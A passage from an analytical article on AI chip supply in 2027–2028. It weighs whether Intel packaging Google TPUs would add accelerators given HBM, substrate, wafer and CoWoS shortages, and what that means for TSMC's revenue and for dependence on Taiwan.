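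Forecasts for 2028 also differ widely. Fubon forecasts 12 to 15 million for TPU v9 alone, more than twice Counterpoint's figure for both TPUs. Fubon may be counting versions that MediaTek doesn't work on, but with a gap this large, any percentage for Intel's share is rough.

CoWoS capacity gives a rough idea of the total supply in 2027. TrendForce's *TSMC Says CoWoS Offers Industry’s Largest Packaging Amid Intel EMIB Rivalry* (2026) cites an expected 115,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, well above the older Deloitte projection. At 130,000 wafers a month and ten packages of 5.5 reticles per wafer, TSMC could start 15.6 million packages in 2027 without expanding further. Smaller packages would raise the number, but some of the packages would be for server CPUs rather than AI chips.

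By the same arithmetic, TSMC would need about 25,000 CoWoS wafers a month to make three million packages of 5.5 reticles itself. If Humufish is the nine-reticle package that Intel has started to make, only about five would fit on a wafer, and TSMC would need 50,000 wafers a month. Intel's contribution would then equal more than a third of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026. But TSMC will have added even more than that during 2026, about 60,000 wafers a month, since Epoch AI puts its CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

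### The scarcest input sets output

Every accelerator needs processor dies, HBM, a substrate and a place on a packaging line. A surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so the number of packages the industry can start is

packages started = min(D, H, S, P)

where D, H, S and P are the numbers of accelerators for which there are enough dies, HBM, substrates and packaging capacity.

Suppose designers want 25 million accelerators in a year, but memory makers can supply HBM for only 15 million. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

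| Input | Enough for, without Intel (millions) | Enough for, with Intel (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 18 | 18 |
| Substrates | 17 | 17 |
| HBM | 15 | 15 |
| Packaging lines | 14.5 | 17.5 |
| **Packages started** | **14.5** | **15** |

Intel adds room for three million packages, but the industry starts only half a million more, because it then runs out of HBM.

The gain in working accelerators is smaller still if Intel's yield is lower than TSMC's. At a 98% yield, TSMC alone would turn 14.5 million starts into 14.21 million accelerators. If starts rise to 15 million, with Intel packaging three million at a 90% yield and TSMC packaging the rest, the total is 14.46 million. That is 250,000 more accelerators, or one for every twelve packages that Intel starts.

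Intel's packaging could even reduce the total supply. If TSMC had room for all 15 million sets of HBM, it would deliver 14.7 million accelerators. Moving three million of those sets to Intel would lower that total by 240,000, because Intel would ruin more of the memory. As argued earlier, a customer in a long queue for CoWoS can reasonably accept a 90% yield, but that choice wastes parts that other customers could have used.

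The formula treats the amount of HBM per accelerator as fixed, but designers can vary it to some extent. Nvidia's stopgap version of Blackwell had four stacks instead of eight. The formula also leaves out who owns the memory. Google is taking over the purchase of HBM for these TPUs from the chip designer Broadcom, which adds a markup of 15% to 20%, according to Counterpoint Research. If Google has enough HBM under contract, Intel's lines could let it build millions of TPUs it otherwise couldn't. Some other designer would get less memory, so Google's supply of chips would rise much more than the world's.

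### Is HBM the scarcest input?

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging held back AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then added CoWoS capacity, and HBM became the tighter limit during 2025. The four largest American designers used nearly all the HBM made in the second half of the year, even though new US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers, who had been buying a lot of it. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

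TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that HBM supply will meet only about 60% of demand by the end of 2027. That figure is shaky, because the same article says memory makers could close the gap by raising output about 12% a year for two years, or 25% in total. Going from 60% of demand to all of it would take 67% more output. The two numbers probably describe different markets or starting points. But most of the new memory plants won't open until 2027 or 2028, so a serious shortage is likely even if 60% is too low. Memory makers also have to consider the risk, raised by Howell (2026) in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, that today's investment will end in overcapacity.

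There is also some evidence that the packaging shortage is easing. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, from the newsletter techsoda, cites TrendForce's projection that the CoWoS supply gap will narrow from about 20% of demand early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, and argues that HBM is now the limit. With a supply of 15.6 million packages, a gap of 10% of demand would be about 1.7 million packages, which Intel's reported volume would more than fill.

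This is hard to reconcile with Wei's statement in July that packaging was limiting his customers' growth. Epoch AI's data end in 2025, and the projection of a 10% gap may have been too optimistic. Both accounts could also be true for different companies. One that secured its memory early may be waiting for CoWoS, while another may have packaging capacity at TSMC but not enough HBM.

In July Intel's Tan and Zinsner named leading-edge wafers, memory and substrates as the industry's main shortages, but not packaging. Tan expected all three to persist for the foreseeable future. Intel sells packaging, so it had no reason to say packaging would be scarce for long, but buyers' offers to suppliers are consistent with the list. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, and even for the lithography machines, according to Epoch AI. No Intel packaging customer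 is known to have made a comparable prepayment.

**Wafers.** Advanced wafers were the easiest of these inputs to get in 2025, because AI used only a small share of them and accelerator designers could outbid makers of phones and PCs. Epoch AI expects that to change as accelerators such as Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. On the July call, Wei said TSMC was working with customers to balance wafer supply among CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre wafers.

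Three million Humufish TPUs would take about 167,000 wafers, or 5% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers that Epoch AI estimates the world made for chips shipped in 2025. This assumes that a wafer holds roughly 60 dies of the largest size, that 60% of them work, and that each TPU uses two, which gives 18 TPUs per wafer. The real number depends on the size of Google's dies, which isn't public. JPMorgan expects the compute die to use TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Humufish would need a larger share of those wafers, because TSMC has only recently started to produce them in volume.

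Factories can't make ordinary substrates without glass cloth, the woven fibre in the core, however many machines they have. *Semiconductors Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), an October newsletter, names glass cloth as the bottleneck and reports that substrate makers consider materials a bigger risk than equipment. A month earlier, Wu (2026) had concluded the opposite in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*.

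The disagreement affects how soon the shortage can end. Second Order by TKN also reports that Nvidia and Tesla are paying for substrate lines at Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a Korean supplier. That money should produce more substrates once the machines arrive if Wu is right about equipment, but if cloth is the limit, the new lines will compete with the old ones for the same material.

EMIB-T does little to relieve a shortage of cloth and film. It needs no interposer, but every substrate that Unimicron rejects wastes both materials, as well as machine time. A lack of EMIB substrates was already limiting Intel's output in the third quarter of 2026.

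HBM is therefore the most likely limit on how many accelerators the world can build through 2027, and packaging is almost as likely. During that time, Intel would mainly change which companies get to build them. Its packaging lines could add many more accelerators in 2028 if the new memory plants open on time and substrate yields improve, but by then they will be competing with a larger TSMC.

### What TSMC gains and what it could lose

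Outside packaging helps TSMC when dies it has already made would otherwise wait for a place on its CoWoS lines, which does seem to happen. According to TrendForce, the Economic Daily News report that described overflow to Malaysia also said that TSMC's packaging had struggled to keep up with its wafer output and that help from Intel could speed up wafer shipments.

Packaging is a larger part of an accelerator's cost than TSMC's accounts might lead one to expect. According to Epoch AI, it accounted for 15% of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, and processor dies for 13%. At the B200 costs given earlier, TSMC gains up to $900 in wafer sales when Intel packages an accelerator that TSMC had no room for, but loses $1,100 in packaging sales when Intel packages one that TSMC could have packaged itself. TSMC's revenue therefore rises only if TSMC had no room for at least 55% of the accelerators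 that Intel packages.

That condition is easy to meet while the CoWoS lines are full, because another customer takes any place Google gives up. It gets harder to meet once the queue is gone. More expensive 2-nanometre dies would help TSMC, since it would earn more from each accelerator that Intel packaged.

A weakness in Wei's argument is that TSMC's advanced wafers are also in short supply. If TSMC can sell every wafer anyway, more packaging at Intel won't increase the number it sells. It would only let TSMC sell more of them as accelerators and fewer as other chips. Intel's packaging would help with dies already waiting to be packaged, but the benefit can't grow faster than TSMC's wafer output.

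The revenue at risk for TSMC is modest. At its second-quarter 2026 rate, TSMC's revenue is about $160 billion a year, including at least $16 billion from packaging. Three million packages at $1,000 each would be worth $3 billion, which is less than 2% of TSMC's total revenue but would matter far more to Intel.

The greater risk for TSMC is losing its hold over customers. TrendForce counts TSMC's ability to do the whole job, from wafer to finished package, as one of its main advantages over Intel. A designer that has already had a chip packaged by Intel knows Intel's engineers and design rules, so it is better placed to try Intel's wafers next. Wei played this down on the July call, saying that choosing a chip process is not like buying milk at 7-Eleven and that moving to a new one takes about five years. TSMC also decides how many wafers each customer gets, which gives it bargaining power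 over any designer that uses Intel only for packaging.

When an analyst asked what TSMC would do if a customer had trouble with EMIB-T, Wei said TSMC would help its customers in any way it could. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) says that TSMC is also reportedly developing a competing "EMIB-like" method of its own. If it succeeds, customers could get a package without an interposer and still have TSMC do the whole job.

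### Does it make AI chips less dependent on Taiwan?

Packaging in Malaysia or New Mexico protects against some disruptions. If an earthquake damaged TSMC's packaging plants but spared its wafer factories, Intel could keep packaging Humufish. It couldn't quickly take over packaging for accelerators designed for CoWoS, because their bumps are in the wrong places for EMIB-T.

A blockade or a war, by contrast, would soon leave Intel with no processors to package. Dies are packaged roughly eight weeks after they are made, so at three million accelerators a year, enough dies for about 460,000 would be between the two steps. Intel could complete only those whose dies had already left Taiwan, plus any from extra stock Google had built up abroad.

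Dependence on Taiwan would fall much further if the dies were also made elsewhere. TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, and it is adding 3-nanometre factories in Arizona, Japan and Taiwan. Its Arizona packaging plant should start work between late 2027 and 2028, according to TrendForce. Until then, Intel could package Arizona dies in New Mexico, so they would not have to cross the Pacific. None of Intel's known packaging customers has announced a plan to do this. Humufish is unlikely to be the first to do so if its compute die uses TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which runs in Taiwan. The latest $100 billion for Arizona is meant for 2-nanometre and newer processes, but it has no firm schedule.

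The other parts have ties to Taiwan too. Unimicron, one of the suppliers developing EMIB-T substrates, is Taiwanese. SK hynix makes its memory in Korea, but TSMC supplies the base die under each of its HBM4 stacks, so a long stoppage at TSMC could leave Intel short of memory as well as processors.
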